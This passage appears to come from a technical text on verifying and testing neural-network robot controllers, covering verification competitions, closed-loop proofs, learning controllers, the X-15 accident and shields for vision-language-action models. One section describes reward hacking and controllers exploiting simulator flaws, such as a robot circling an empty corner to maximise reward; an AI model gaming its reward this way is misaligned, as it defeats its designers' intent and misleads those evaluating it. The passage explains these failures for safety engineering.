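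Eight of the 13 verifiers gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN gave one such answer. Vibecheck, which came second overall, gave none. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with an AI coding tool.

Rounding can also lead tools to report conflicting results. In a separate set of 50 checks on an adaptive cruise controller, α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs and Vibecheck reported 17 counterexamples. These total 51, so the results must have conflicted on at least one check, yet neither tool lost points. The rules accept a counterexample that misses by up to 0.0001, because different programs round the same calculation differently. Engineers using these tools should therefore prove properties with a margin. Ladner and colleagues also want tools eventually to output proofs that a separate program can check.

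### Robustness, output limits and closed-loop safety

People often call a network "verified" without naming the property they mean. The two-unit network shows how much this matters. Suppose x is a robot's distance from a wall in metres and y is its speed towards the wall in metres per second. The robot gets a new command every 0.1 seconds and changes speed instantly.

| Claim | For this robot | True? |
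|---|---|---|
| Local robustness: small changes around one input barely change the output | At 0.9 metres, an error of 1 centimetre in the distance changes the speed by at most 2 centimetres per second | Yes |
| Input-output property: every input in a range gives an acceptable output | At any distance up to 1 metre, the speed is at most 1 metre per second | Yes |
| Closed-loop safety: the robot stays safe over time | The robot never hits the wall | Only if it starts at least 0.5 metres away |

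Starting 0.9 metres from the wall, the robot slows down as it approaches the 0.5-metre mark and never passes it. Starting from 0.4 metres, it moves at 0.2 metres per second at first and speeds up as it approaches the wall, because the network's output rises again below 0.5 metres. It hits the wall within 0.9 seconds, at 0.86 metres per second. The first two proofs are correct, but neither includes the robot's motion.

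The same gap exists for ACAS Xu. Katz and colleagues proved properties of the advice it gives, but left to future work whether aircraft that follow that advice avoid each other.

To prove closed-loop safety, engineers can calculate the set of all positions the robot could reach after each step. They start with a range of distances, bound the network's output over that range, apply the equations of motion, and repeat with the new range. If the range never touches the wall, the robot is safe for that many steps. The difficulty is that small overestimates build up. Here the robot starts between 0.8 and 1 metre from the wall:

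| Time | Distances the robot can actually reach | Distances according to interval bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0.80 to 1.00 m | 0.80 to 1.00 m |
| 0.1 s | 0.74 to 0.90 m | 0.70 to 0.94 m |
| 0.5 s | 0.60 to 0.66 m | 0.38 to 0.87 m |
| 1.1 s | 0.53 to 0.54 m | −0.10 to 0.87 m |

After 1.1 seconds, interval bounds can no longer rule out a collision, although the robot never gets within half a metre of the wall. The method treats distance and speed as unrelated, so its bounds include a robot at the nearest possible position moving at the speed it would have at the farthest. Specialised tools keep track of how distance and speed are related. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, uses geometric shapes called zonotopes, while POLAR, one of several tools cited in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026), uses polynomials. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming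 Language Challenge* (2025) notes that another annual competition, ARCH-COMP, has a category for such systems, in which a network controls something described by equations of motion.

In a second approach, engineers train another network to act as an invariant or Lyapunov function, then check that it has the required properties throughout a region, so they don't have to follow the robot step by step. The 2026 competition included 12 such checks in a set called cersyve, for control tasks with two to six state variables. Three tools solved all 12, proving six and finding counterexamples to the other six. Another 80 checks concerned the stability of a simulated drone that moves in a vertical plane. Two tools solved all 80, proving 68 and finding counterexamples to 12, and no other tool proved any.

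These results extend the Lyapunov and invariant methods to learned controllers, but the drone model was a small neural network that approximated the usual equations of motion. A proof about this model applies to the real drone only if engineers can also bound the difference between the two.

### Why nobody can specify "every image containing a person"

All the networks in these closed-loop checks take a few physical quantities as input, so a condition such as "the intruder is more than 10 kilometres away" is a simple inequality. For a network that takes camera images as input, the corresponding condition might be "the image contains a person", and there is no formula for that. Such a formula would have to separate images with a person from all others using only the 921,600 colour values in a 640 × 480 image. Anyone who could write it could use it as the detector and wouldn't need the network.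 This problem is the perception gap, and researchers have tried several ways to get around it.

Most of the competition's image checks test local robustness, meaning whether changing every pixel of one correctly classified image by a small amount could change the network's answer. These checks help find fragile networks. No tool proved robustness in any of the 45 checks on the traffic-sign classifiers in the table. Even a successful proof covers only slight variations of one image. It would not cover a person putting on a different coat, which changes thousands of pixels by large amounts.

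Training a network to be provably robust can also leave it with low accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe classifiers trained this way on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. One trained to tolerate changes of up to 2 levels out of 255 in each colour value classified 84% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove robustness for 66%. For another trained to tolerate changes of up to 8 levels, the figures were 57% and 35%.

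A more realistic method varies the camera's position instead of the pixels. The MetaRoom benchmark uses detailed three-dimensional scans of rooms to calculate how an image changes as the camera moves. The best tools solved 99 of its 100 checks, but the movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre, which a robot driving at half a metre per second covers in 20 microseconds.

Researchers can also replace the camera with a generative model, a network that turns a few numbers into a realistic image. They connect its output to the controller's input and verify the two as one network. In a benchmark based on an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera, the combined network has only four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two numbers that stand for everything else that affects the image. Each check tests whether the controller's output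 stays within a margin of a simple linear formula, which engineers could then use in a closed-loop proof. Nine tools solved all 60 checks, proving 59 and finding a counterexample to the other.

This is the most promising of these methods for robots, since it connects images to physical positions and the images look like real scenes. But the proof covers only images that the generative model can produce, and two numbers can't represent every combination of rain, shadows, worn paint and parked vehicles. TR 5469 warns that a model can't learn what isn't in its data, which applies to the generative model too. If no training image showed a fuel truck on the taxiway, the proof probably doesn't cover one. Before relying on such a proof, engineers would have to show by testing that real camera images closely match the generated ones.

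For most robots today, it is better to state reliable detection as an explicit assumption, as in the three-line argument about a BDI agent, and to test how often that assumption fails. TR 5469 describes how to choose the test data. Engineers first list the hazardous situations, then check that the data covers each one with all its reasonable variations, that there are enough examples, and that the network's outputs stay stable across similar inputs. The measured failure rate is weaker evidence than a proof, but it applies to real images.

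### Flaws in scores and simulators

Reinforcement learning adds two more ways for a controller to go wrong, because the reward and the simulator are both proxies for what the engineers want. TR 5469 mentions "reward hacking", in which a model earns a high reward without doing what its designers intended. If engineers rewarded the parcel robot for each metre it drove without a collision, it could earn the maximum by circling an empty corner all day, like the spinning robot that Floreano and Mondada described. More training wouldn't help, because the robot would already be maximizing its reward. A closed-loop proof that it never hits anyone would also succeed, so only a liveness requirement would catch the fault.

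A controller can exploit an error in the simulator in the same way. If the simulated tyres never slip, the robot may learn to drive fast and swerve at the last moment, which earns a high reward in simulation but causes a crash on a waxed floor. Such errors are more dangerous in training than in an ordinary test, because training favours any behaviour that scores well, including behaviour that works only because of the error.

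Floreano and Mondada avoided simulated physics by evolving their networks on the real robot, but this was slow. Even their ten-day experiment relied on a simulated battery, because waiting for the real one to run down and recharge would have made it take about six years. Because evolution on real robots is so slow, Harvey and colleagues expected most of it to take place in simulation. They recommended building the simulator from measurements of the real sensors and motors, testing evolved controllers on the real robot at regular intervals, and adding random noise at every level so that a controller can't depend on fine details. They also doubted that simulation would remain adequate as robots and their surroundings became more complex.

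Developers of walking robots now use a much larger version of the same idea. Figure AI's *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how the company trained a network to control its Figure 02 humanoid. Thousands of simulated robots walked in parallel, producing years of experience in a few hours. The company rewarded the network for resembling recorded human walking, keeping to the commanded speed, saving power, and coping with pushes and uneven ground. Each simulated robot had slightly different physical properties, a technique called domain randomisation, so that the network would learn to control a range of robots that might include the real one. On the real robot, a separate feedback loop corrects the motors' torque about a thousand times a second to compensate for errors in the motor model.

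Figure AI reports that the network worked on the real robots without further training, and showed ten of them walking with the same weights. This is good evidence that the method transfers from simulation to hardware, but it doesn't show how often the robot falls. The company acknowledges that a policy trained in simulation "is guaranteed to work only on these simulated robots". Training doesn't guarantee even that, because it tries only a sample of the possible robots and pushes. If the simulated floors had friction coefficients between 0.4 and 1, the training also provides no evidence about a wet floor with a coefficient of 0.2.

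A closed-loop proof for a 30-joint humanoid is far beyond the tasks in the 2026 competition. The largest cersyve task has six state variables, while the humanoid's joints alone need 60. Engineers can prove simpler properties, such as a limit on the torque each motor receives, but they have to rely on simulations and physical tests to check whether the robot stays upright. TR 5469 recommends using both, with evidence that the simulator's results match the real robot's, because some effects, such as hardware delays in feedback loops, are difficult to simulate.

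## Controllers that go on learning in use

A frozen network at least remains the network that engineers tested. Other controllers change after delivery, in one of these ways:

| Kind of change | What changes | When | Example for the parcel robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive control | A few gains, such as k and c in a PD controller | During every movement | It corrects harder when a heavy parcel makes it sluggish |
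| Reinforcement learning on the job | Some or all of a network's weights | During or between tasks | It tries different ways round a crowd and keeps those that save time |
| Fine-tuning on collected data | Some or all of the weights | Between shifts | It retrains its person detector on images from its own building |
| Updates by the manufacturer | Weights, code or both | At each release | It receives a network trained on data from many robots |

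European lawmakers use the term "self-evolving behaviour" for machines that change their own behaviour.

### Why a proof lapses

A proof or a test campaign concerns one set of parameters, and a learning robot soon runs another. Take the two-unit network from the previous section and let learning change one of its weights, w:

y = ReLU(wx − 1) + ReLU(1 − 2x)

The network must keep y at or below 1.5 for every x between 0 and 1. With w = 2, it meets this requirement because y never exceeds 1. If learning raises w to 3, an input of x = 1 gives ReLU(2) + ReLU(−1) = 2, which exceeds the limit. The proof for w = 2 is still correct, but it doesn't apply to the network now on the robot.

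According to TR 5469, a technical report that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted, continuous improvement undermines verification and validation because behaviour gradually moves away from what engineers tested. Ordinary programming can also have this effect, as it did with the Remote Agent, but a learning robot can change its controller without a programmer's involvement.

The solution is to prove the property for every parameter value that learning may reach. The graph of each term in the formula bends only upwards, so the graph of their sum does too, and its highest point is at x = 0 or x = 1. At x = 0, y is 1 whatever w is. At x = 1, y is w − 1. The property therefore holds for every w from 2 to 2.5. If the program resets w to the nearest end of that range whenever a learning step takes it outside, this proof covers every value of w the robot can learn, whatever the data.

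Proofs about motion need more care, because a controller can be stable at every fixed setting but unstable while the setting changes. Suppose a robot under a PD controller with very weak damping swings back and forth past its mark, and a learning rule sets k to 1 while the robot moves away and to 4 while it returns. Ignoring damping, a robot that passes the mark at speed v travels a distance v/√k before turning back. It therefore moves out a distance v with k = 1, then returns through the mark at speed 2v with k = 4. Its speed doubles on every half-swing, although the damping would let it settle if k stayed at either value. The earlier stability proof fails because its function L = kx²/2 + v²/2 rises whenever k does.

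### Proofs that include the learning

Adaptive control theory deals with this by treating the changing gains as part of the system's state. Suppose a robot's deviation x from its path changes at the rate ax + u, where u is the steering correction and a is an unknown constant that depends on the load. The controller sets u = −kx and raises k at the rate x², so it corrects harder for as long as the robot is off course. Let

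L = x²/2 + (k − a − 1)²/2

The rate of change of L is x(ax − kx) + (k − a − 1)x², which simplifies to −x². L therefore never rises, so the deviation and the gain both stay bounded. The deviation also shrinks to zero, and the engineers don't need to know a to guarantee this.

The proof assumes that the steering delivers whatever correction the controller commands. If a is 1 and the largest possible correction is also 1, any deviation above 1 keeps growing, however high the gain. The proof also assumes perfect measurement. A sensor error of 0.1 raises the gain k by 0.01 a second, or 36 an hour, even when the robot is exactly on its path. A robot with delays in its steering starts to oscillate when the gain is too high.

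The algebra takes one line for a controller with a single gain, but a network with millions of weights needs bounds on its output for every combination of weights that learning might produce. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) give each weight its own permitted range and calculate interval bounds on the output. This takes at most four times as much computation as running the network. The obstacle is that the bounds get looser with every layer. If each unit adds up 100 inputs with weights of 0.1, an uncertainty of 1 in every input becomes 10 in the sum, and 100 one layer later. In practice most of these errors would cancel, but interval bounds must cover the case in which they all add up.

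The final bound is useful only if the ranges for the early layers are tiny. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues acknowledge that this can effectively freeze those layers in a deep network. In one experiment they retrained only the last layer of an image classifier. Retraining that layer alone may be enough to add a new kind of parcel, but probably not to adapt to a new camera. Their guarantee also applies to average accuracy, which they estimate from a sample. With 10,000 test images and 99% confidence, their formula requires a margin of about 1.5 percentage points. Average accuracy can stay within that margin even if the network gets much worse at detecting a small group, such as wheelchair users.

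### The X-15 accident

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that flew from 1959 to 1968. One of the three built, the X-15-3, had an adaptive controller, the MH-96, because the aircraft needed different gains in thick air than at the edge of space. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2008) explains how it worked. High gains made the aircraft respond well but could make it oscillate. The MH-96 therefore kept raising its gains until it detected oscillation at the frequencies where engineers expected trouble, and then lowered them. Pilots generally rated the X-15-3 at least as highly as the fixed-gain aircraft.

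On 15 November 1967, the X-15-3 broke up on its 65th flight, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* (Barshi, Statler and Orr) reconstructs the sequence. A minute after launch, arcing in the motor of a wing-tip experiment disturbed the aircraft's electrical system. The aircraft drifted off its heading and later went into a spin. It came out of the spin in an upside-down dive, and seven seconds later its adaptive controller, the MH-96, began to swing the control surfaces between their limits at their maximum rate, 26 degrees a second. The aircraft started to break up 17 seconds after that.

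Barshi and colleagues conclude that the electrical fault started the accident and that the oscillation destroyed the aircraft. People had also missed several chances to prevent the accident. Managers didn't consider the experiment critical to flight, so they hadn't required environmental testing of it. Ground controllers kept telling Adams that the flight looked good after he had reported malfunction lights. The oscillation would probably not have occurred if he had disengaged the MH-96 when he switched to manual control.

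Engineers knew that the MH-96 tended to oscillate near its maximum gain. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* lists actuator rate limiting among the problems found during preflight development. The short proof above leaves out this kind of limit. When a control surface can't move as fast as the controller commands, the correction arrives late and may push the aircraft the wrong way.

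Dydek and colleagues simulated the accident by assuming that the electrical fault removed 80% of the effect of one control surface. The simulated aircraft crashed with a reconstruction of the MH-96 but completed its flight with a modern adaptive controller that has a stability proof. These results don't justify their conclusion that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with such a controller. The 80% loss is a guess about what the fault did, and the simulation didn't reproduce the recovery from the spin. The proof also allows for a limit on how far the surfaces can move but not on how fast, and in the real accident they were also moving at their maximum rate.

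As of 2014, the X-15 Flight 3-65 accident was the only fatal accident to a crew flying with an adaptive flight control system, according to Dennehy, Orr and colleagues in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*. NASA still planned to use an adaptive controller on its Space Launch System rocket, with concepts borrowed from the X-15's controller, according to its article *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*.

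### NASA's learning F-15

NASA later put a neural network that learned in flight on a modified F-15 fighter. The network added to a conventional controller's corrections to compensate for damage such as a jammed tail surface. *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* (Larson, Burken and colleagues, 2009) cites a Lyapunov proof that the network's weights and the aircraft's tracking error stay bounded. But a bounded error can still be large enough to break a wing, so the team spent most of its effort on testing and on limiting what the network could do.

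The network ran on a single processor with no backup. The team worried most about a "hardover", in which a fault drives a control surface rapidly to one side and holds it there. The first monitor switched the aircraft back to its conventional controller whenever a quantity such as acceleration passed a limit. In a simulated hardover the monitor acted at 6 g, but momentum carried the aircraft to about 10.5 g.

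The engineers then built a "floating limiter", which lets the network's commands change quickly within a window that itself moves slowly. If a command keeps moving in one direction, it reaches the edge of the window, where the limiter holds it and signals the network to stop learning. If the command stays at the edge for more than 0.1 to 0.25 seconds, depending on the axis, the conventional controller takes over. With this limiter, the same hardover peaked at about 2.3 g.

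To check the limiter, the team simulated each demanding manoeuvre repeatedly, inserting a hardover half a second later each time, so a 20-second manoeuvre took 40 runs. As a rule, they didn't fly any condition where the simulated load exceeded 80% of the airframe's design limit. In a flight with a tail surface locked in place, the aircraft's motion closely matched the simulation. The demonstration was sound, but mainly because the aircraft would still have had the limiter and the conventional controller if the network had learned something useless.

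### Learning inside a proved safe set

In *SafeAdapt*, Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) applied the idea of a permitted range to small networks trained by reinforcement learning. They tested it on Frozen Lake, a standard exercise in which a simulated agent must cross a grid without falling into holes. They trained a network on one lake, retrained it on a second with holes in different places, and checked whether it could still cross the first safely.

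Their method needs a list of the safe moves on every square next to a hole. A program then finds a range for each weight such that any network within those ranges prefers a safe move on all the listed squares. After each training step, the program moves any weight that has left its range back to the nearest limit. The researchers compared this with unrestricted retraining and with a common method that penalises changes to weights that mattered for the old task. These are averages over ten training runs on a 4 by 4 grid:

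| Retraining method | Safe crossings of the first lake | Reached the goal on the first lake | Reached the goal on the second lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 10% | 0% | 100% |
| Penalty for changing important weights | 60% | 30% | 100% |
| Weights kept within proved ranges | 100% | 90% | 100% |

After unrestricted retraining, the network still chose a safe move on 88% of the squares next to holes. A test that sampled those squares at random would have made it look far safer than it was, because an unsafe choice on one square of the usual route is enough to make nearly every crossing fail.

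The guarantee covers only the first lake. Extending it to the second would require a list of that lake's holes and a new proof. The method also requires a finite number of situations, as on a grid, which rules out settings such as a hospital corridor. On an 8 by 8 grid, the restricted network did slightly worse than the others on the new lake, which suggests that the proved ranges leave less room to learn as the task grows.

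*Provably Correct Training of Neural Network Controllers Using Reachability Analysis* (2021) is closer to robotics. Its method also adjusts the weights during training to keep them within proved limits, but derives those limits from a finite model of the system's motion. The researchers used it on a real robotic vehicle. Engineers can instead leave the weights free and add a shield that overrides the learner's unsafe actions, though Anisimov and colleagues point out that a shield may hide that the learner has forgotten how to behave safely.

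### Rechecking after an update

A simpler policy is to let the robot collect data but not change itself. Engineers retrain the network elsewhere, freeze it, and check the new version before any robot uses it. The methods for frozen networks then apply to every version. For small networks with a few physical inputs, such as those for ACAS Xu, rechecking is quick. For a network that reads camera images, most of the evidence comes from tests. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues note that repeating all the tests is often impractical because of the cost, the delay or the loss of access to the original data.

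Retesting only what an update was meant to change can work for a behaviour tree, where an engineer can see which branches are new. It is much less reliable for a neural network, whose behaviours all depend on the same weights. If retraining on images of wheelchair users made a detector miss more children, a test set of only wheelchair users wouldn't reveal it.

A proof can sometimes still hold after the controller changes if it had a margin. In the two-unit network with w = 2, y never exceeds 1, which leaves a margin of 0.5. Since x is at most 1, y rises by no more than w does, so an increase in w of up to 0.5 needs no new proof. But engineers have to measure the change from the last version they fully checked. Ten updates of 0.1 are each within the margin, but together they raise w to 3, where the property fails. *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (2024)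 presents a related technique that uses the small size of each training step to make rechecking faster.

For most robots, the best of these policies is to freeze each version and recheck it fully. This slows improvement, but it doesn't require a proof about millions of changing weights.

### Monitoring for drift

Even a frozen controller can become outdated, so engineers also need to notice when the evidence for it no longer applies. TR 5469 distinguishes two causes. In data drift, the inputs change, for example because a replacement sensor has a different bias. In concept drift, the correct response to the same inputs changes. For example, if a manufacturer raises the parcel robot's top speed from 1 to 2 metres per second, the distance it needs to accelerate safely towards a fixed obstacle rises from 0.41 to 1.31 metres. A scan of someone standing a metre away looks the same as before, so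 a monitor that only compares new scans with old ones would not raise an alarm.

For the learning F-15, Gupta, Guenther and colleagues built a tool that calculates a confidence interval for the network's output as it learns. In simulation, the interval was narrow in normal flight, widened sharply after a control surface failed, and narrowed again as the network adapted. A pilot would be able to treat a wide interval as a warning to distrust the network. A narrow interval is weaker evidence that the network is right, because a network can settle on a wrong correction.

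Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC-2*, propose checking throughout a robot's working life whether its behaviour and surroundings remain within the region for which it was certified. If its behaviour moves outside the region, the operator restricts what it may do. If its surroundings do, the robot needs a new certification, even though nothing inside it has changed. For robots that keep learning, they suggest agreeing in advance how much the controller may change, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for some medical software. Separating the two responses is sensible, but they concede that nobody can directly measure how far a robot is from the region. Operators would have to rely on indirect signs, and someone would have to show that those signs appear before the robot becomes dangerous.

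### The risk of exploration

Reinforcement learning carries a further hazard even if every finished version of the controller is safe. To discover better actions, the learner must sometimes try actions whose results are unknown. Suppose a robot makes ten decisions a second and chooses its action at random in one of every hundred, or once every ten seconds on average. If one random action in a thousand is dangerous, the robot does something dangerous about every 2.8 hours, however good its other decisions are.

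The guarantee in *SafeAdapt* doesn't cover an agent that is exploring. It assumes that the agent always takes the most probable move, whereas an exploring agent chooses moves at random according to their probabilities. On a square with three safe moves and one unsafe move, the proof requires the safe moves to have a combined probability above 75%. At least one safe move must then be above 25% and the unsafe move below 25%, so the unsafe move is never the most probable. But an exploring agent could still take it on almost a quarter of its visits to that square.

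Forbidding every action that might be unsafe limits what the robot can learn, which TR 5469 identifies as the basic problem of safe exploration. A robot that never brakes hard won't find out how much grip the floor has. Engineers can let it practise in a simulator or a fenced area, but the simulator may be wrong and the fenced area's floor may differ from the floor where the robot will work.

Some learning needs no risky trials. The train controller of Feng and colleagues shortens its stopping distance only after measurements justify it. A parcel robot could learn about its floor in the same way, by keeping the stopping distance needed for a slippery floor until it has braked hard in an empty corridor and measured a shorter one.

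## Vision-language-action models and other foundation models

Learning during operation is slow and sometimes dangerous, so many developers start from a foundation model, a large network already trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a foundation model that turns camera images and a verbal instruction directly into robot actions. With a VLA, someone would tell the parcel robot "take this parcel to the far door", and one network would produce the movements without a separate route planner or behaviour tree.

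### From an instruction to thirty actions

*CogACT2* (Liang, Luo et al., 2026) describes a fairly simple VLA for robot arms, with 2.4 billion parameters. It consists of two networks. The first, a vision-language model already trained on images and text, takes in the instruction and up to four images: the current views from a main camera and from a camera on each wrist, and the main camera's view one second earlier. The second network, the action transformer, combines the first network's output with the current state of the grippers and produces the next 30 actions, called a chunk. For a robot with two grippers, each action consists of 20 numbers that give both grippers' target positions, orientations and openings. The developers trained the model on 9,844 hours of robot demonstrations, as well as on videos of human hands and on movements computed from still images.

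The action transformer produces a chunk by flow matching, which refines random numbers into actions. In training, the developers mix the correct actions A with random noise ε to get (1 − τ)A + τε, where τ runs from 0 (no noise) to 1 (only noise), and the network learns to recover A. In use, the program starts from pure noise, gets the network's estimate of the correct actions, moves part of the way towards it, and repeats. Suppose an action is a single number that starts at 0.9. If the first estimate is 0.2, moving halfway gives 0.55. If the next estimate is 0.3, moving the rest of the way gives 0.3.

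The random start is useful because many tasks have several good solutions. A robot can grasp a mug by the handle or by the rim, but an average of the two grasps might miss the mug. With flow matching, different noise can lead to different grasps. But the randomness also means that a VLA may respond differently to identical images. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Looking Back to Move Forward* that the robot can also switch between two good plans from one chunk to the next, which makes the movement jerky and can ruin the task.

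### Why nobody can verify a VLA end to end

Size is one obstacle to verifying these models. CogACT2 is about 180,000 times as large as an ACAS Xu network and 17 times as large as VGGNet-16, the largest network in the table of verification results above. The program also runs the action transformer several times for each chunk, and a proof would have to cover every pass. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) states that existing tools can handle only networks far smaller than any modern foundation model.

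A faster verification tool would not close the perception gap, because no formula defines which images contain a person. Instructions pose a similar problem, since people can phrase the same request in countless ways and no formula specifies exactly which sentences express it.

The output has no specification either. ACAS Xu could give only five pieces of advice, so engineers could list which were wrong in a given encounter. For "put the mug on the shelf", the valid movements form a huge continuous set that depends on the mug's position, shape and weight and on everything near it. A VLA learns from examples from this set, but its developers never define all of it, so a verification tool can check the output only against simple limits, such as a maximum speed.

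### High scores from memorised scenes

The main evidence that a VLA works is therefore its success rate in tests. The most widely used benchmark is LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tasks such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) noticed that LIBERO's test tasks are the same as its training tasks, apart from barely visible differences in where the objects start. They altered the tasks and tested three VLAs (OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5) on the new versions.

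Models that had succeeded more than 90% of the time on the original tasks often fell to 0% when the researchers moved the objects or changed the task. The best success rate with moved objects was 38%, by π0.5 on one group of tasks. The models' failures suggest that they had memorised movements. When the researchers replaced the salad dressing with a can of soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, the robot grasped at the air where it usually stood. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx", the robot made nearly the same movement as before.

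Newer models do better, but the same weakness remains. The table combines results from CogACT2 with a comparison in *An Action Is Worth One Patch* (2026), which introduced a model called PatchWAM:

| Change to the tasks | π0 | PatchWAM (September 2026) | CogACT2 (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3% | 98.4% | 99.4% |
| Objects look different | 90.5% | 80.8% | 87.7% |
| Instruction has the same meaning in other words | 90.5% | 96.8% | 98.9% |
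| Objects are in different places | 0.0% | 8.8% | 32.7% |
| The task is different | 0.0% | 5.0% | 33.5% |

The high scores for reworded instructions are weak evidence that the models understand language, because a model that ignores its instructions would also score well. The last row is more informative, since a robot can succeed there only by doing something other than the task it practised. CogACT2's score of 99.4% on the original tasks therefore gives little indication of how it would perform in a kitchen where someone has moved the mugs.

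### FEARL: a small network that chooses the action

Corsi and colleagues get round the size of the large network by not verifying it. Their framework, FEARL, divides the controller in two:

1. A large controller, which may be a VLA, reads the images and the instruction and reduces them to a vector of between 12 and 128 numbers. A final function keeps each number between −1 and 1.
2. A small network called the safety module reads this vector together with simple sensor data, such as 11 laser range readings or the robot's position. It chooses the action.

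The safety module has two layers of 32 units. In the version with a VLA, the module has about 2,000 parameters and the VLA has about 256 million. Verification covers only the safety module. Under each rule, the module must never choose certain actions when certain sensor readings are within a given range, whatever numbers the large controller sends.

A simpler module shows why the limits on those numbers matter. Suppose it reads one distance s, in metres, and one number z from the large controller, and drives forward only if 4s + z is greater than 2. Within 0.2 metres of an obstacle, 4s is at most 0.8 and z is at most 1, so the sum is at most 1.8 and the robot never drives forward, even if the large controller has badly misread the scene. Farther away, z can affect the decision. At 0.5 metres, for example, the robot drives forward if z is positive. If z had no upper limit, a large enough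 value could make the robot drive forward at any distance, so the rule that it never does so within 0.2 metres would be false.

For the real module, Corsi and colleagues used ε-ProVe, a tool that divides the possible inputs into boxes, samples points in them, and certifies the boxes where the module appears to follow the rules. While the robot is running, its actions go straight to the motors if the input is in a certified box. Otherwise, a shield checks each action and replaces it if it breaks a rule.

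The researchers tested this on a simulated dot in a square arena, a simulated wheeled robot indoors, and a simulated four-legged robot outdoors:

| Task | Share of inputs certified | Verification time | Success without shield | Success with shield | Violations without shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot in an arena | 99.4% | 23 seconds | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Indoor, custom controller | 78.9% | 1,522 seconds | 73.1% | 71.3% | 1.3% |
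| Indoor, VLA | 91.2% | 2,691 seconds | 80.1% | 68.2% | 2.7% |
| Outdoor | 82.7% | 3,271 seconds | 89.6% | 87.2% | 1.6% |

With the shield on, there were no violations in any task, and every verification took less than an hour. The shield had little effect on success except with the VLA, where it replaced only 1.13% of actions but success fell by 12 percentage points. That is far more than the 2.7% of runs in which there was a violation to prevent. One likely reason is that the rules also forbid some safe actions, since a robot can often turn safely within 0.2 metres of a wall. The rules can also conflict when obstacles are that close on both sides, because together they forbid turning left, turning right and driving forward, which are the robot's only three actions.

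Corsi and colleagues then ran a physical wheeled robot in an arena of 2.5 by 1.8 metres. The large controller processed only language, and a tracking system supplied the robot's position, so these runs didn't test the VLA. In 18 runs with the shield, the robot reached its goal 11 times and never collided. Without the shield, it reached its goal in the same share of runs (61.1%) but collided in 27.8%. Eighteen runs without a collision are still consistent with a true collision rate of up to about 15%. One failure does support the design. When the tracker gave a wrong position, the robot went astray but kept avoiding obstacles, because the safety module had its own sensor.

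### What FEARL's guarantee covers

The guarantee is probabilistic. With 99.99% confidence, at most 0.5% of the certified region, measured by volume, consists of inputs for which the module breaks a rule. But a robot doesn't spend equal time in every part of that region. If d is how many times more often the robot encounters its most common inputs than it would if all inputs were equally likely, the violation rate is at most

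0.5% × certified share × d

For the VLA version, the bound is 0.46% if d is 1 and 46% if d is 100. If d is above about 220, the bound exceeds 100% and is uninformative. Neighbouring laser rays usually hit the same wall, so real scans fill only a tiny part of the space of possible scans, and d is probably far larger than 220. For the indoor robot, the absence of violations in simulation is better evidence than the formula. The shield also ignores certified inputs, so it wouldn't catch a mistake on them. There are only three actions and five rules to check, so engineers could leave the shield on all the time.

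Each rule also covers a single action. The indoor robot moves at most 6 centimetres in a quarter-second step, so a limit of 0.2 metres is enough in front of a wall. But a person walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 37 centimetres in the same time. Protecting that person would take a rule based on stopping distances, like the rules for the ground robots described earlier.

The rules themselves need validation. As written, each indoor rule applies only if two or three neighbouring rays all measure 0.2 metres or less. The rays are 18 degrees apart, which is about 6 centimetres at that distance. A thin table leg straight ahead might block only one ray, and then no rule would stop the robot from hitting it.

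Other parts of the system have to work too. If a ray returns no valid reading, the physical robot's software records the maximum distance of 3 metres, so a surface that reflects no light back to the scanner looks like open space. The outdoor proof assumes that a separate walking controller completes every movement, so it doesn't cover slips or falls. Corsi and colleagues acknowledge that their method also excludes hazards that depend on what an object is, such as a glass cup too near the edge of a table.

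### LEAP: writing down the valid actions

FEARL's rules list a few forbidden actions. Fan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *LEAP*, instead use a language model to write down what makes an action valid for the task at hand. It writes in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. For "pick up the mug", the system works like this:

1. Perception software measures the scene from camera images. The language model states each uncertain quantity, such as the mug's position, as a range.
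2. The language model writes the conditions that a valid action must satisfy. Some come from the instruction, some from physics and some from the robot's limits. It takes the physics from a library of laws, and Lean rejects any condition that mixes units.
3. A solver searches for joint movements that satisfy the conditions.
4. A checker works out the worst case of each condition over all the ranges.
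5. If every condition holds in the worst case, the robot carries out the plan. If not, the language model can request more measurements or revise what it wrote, but it can't change the goal.

The checker uses interval arithmetic, as do the interval bounds for neural networks. One condition for lifting an object between two fingers is 2μN ≥ mg, where μ is the friction coefficient, N the gripping force, m the mass and g the acceleration due to gravity. Suppose μ is between 0.3 and 0.5 and a cup has a mass between 0.32 and 0.40 kilograms. With a grip of 5 newtons, friction may support only 3.0 newtons, while the cup may weigh 3.9 newtons, so the checker doesn't certify the plan. With a grip of 7 newtons, friction supports at least 4.2 newtons, which is enough for every combination of friction and mass in these ranges.

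The first grip might have worked, so a failed check doesn't show that an action is bad. When the ranges are too wide for a certificate, the system can use random samples to estimate how likely the plan is to meet the conditions, and the user decides whether to allow such plans. This extends the plan checking described earlier from facts such as "the gripper is empty" to forces and distances.

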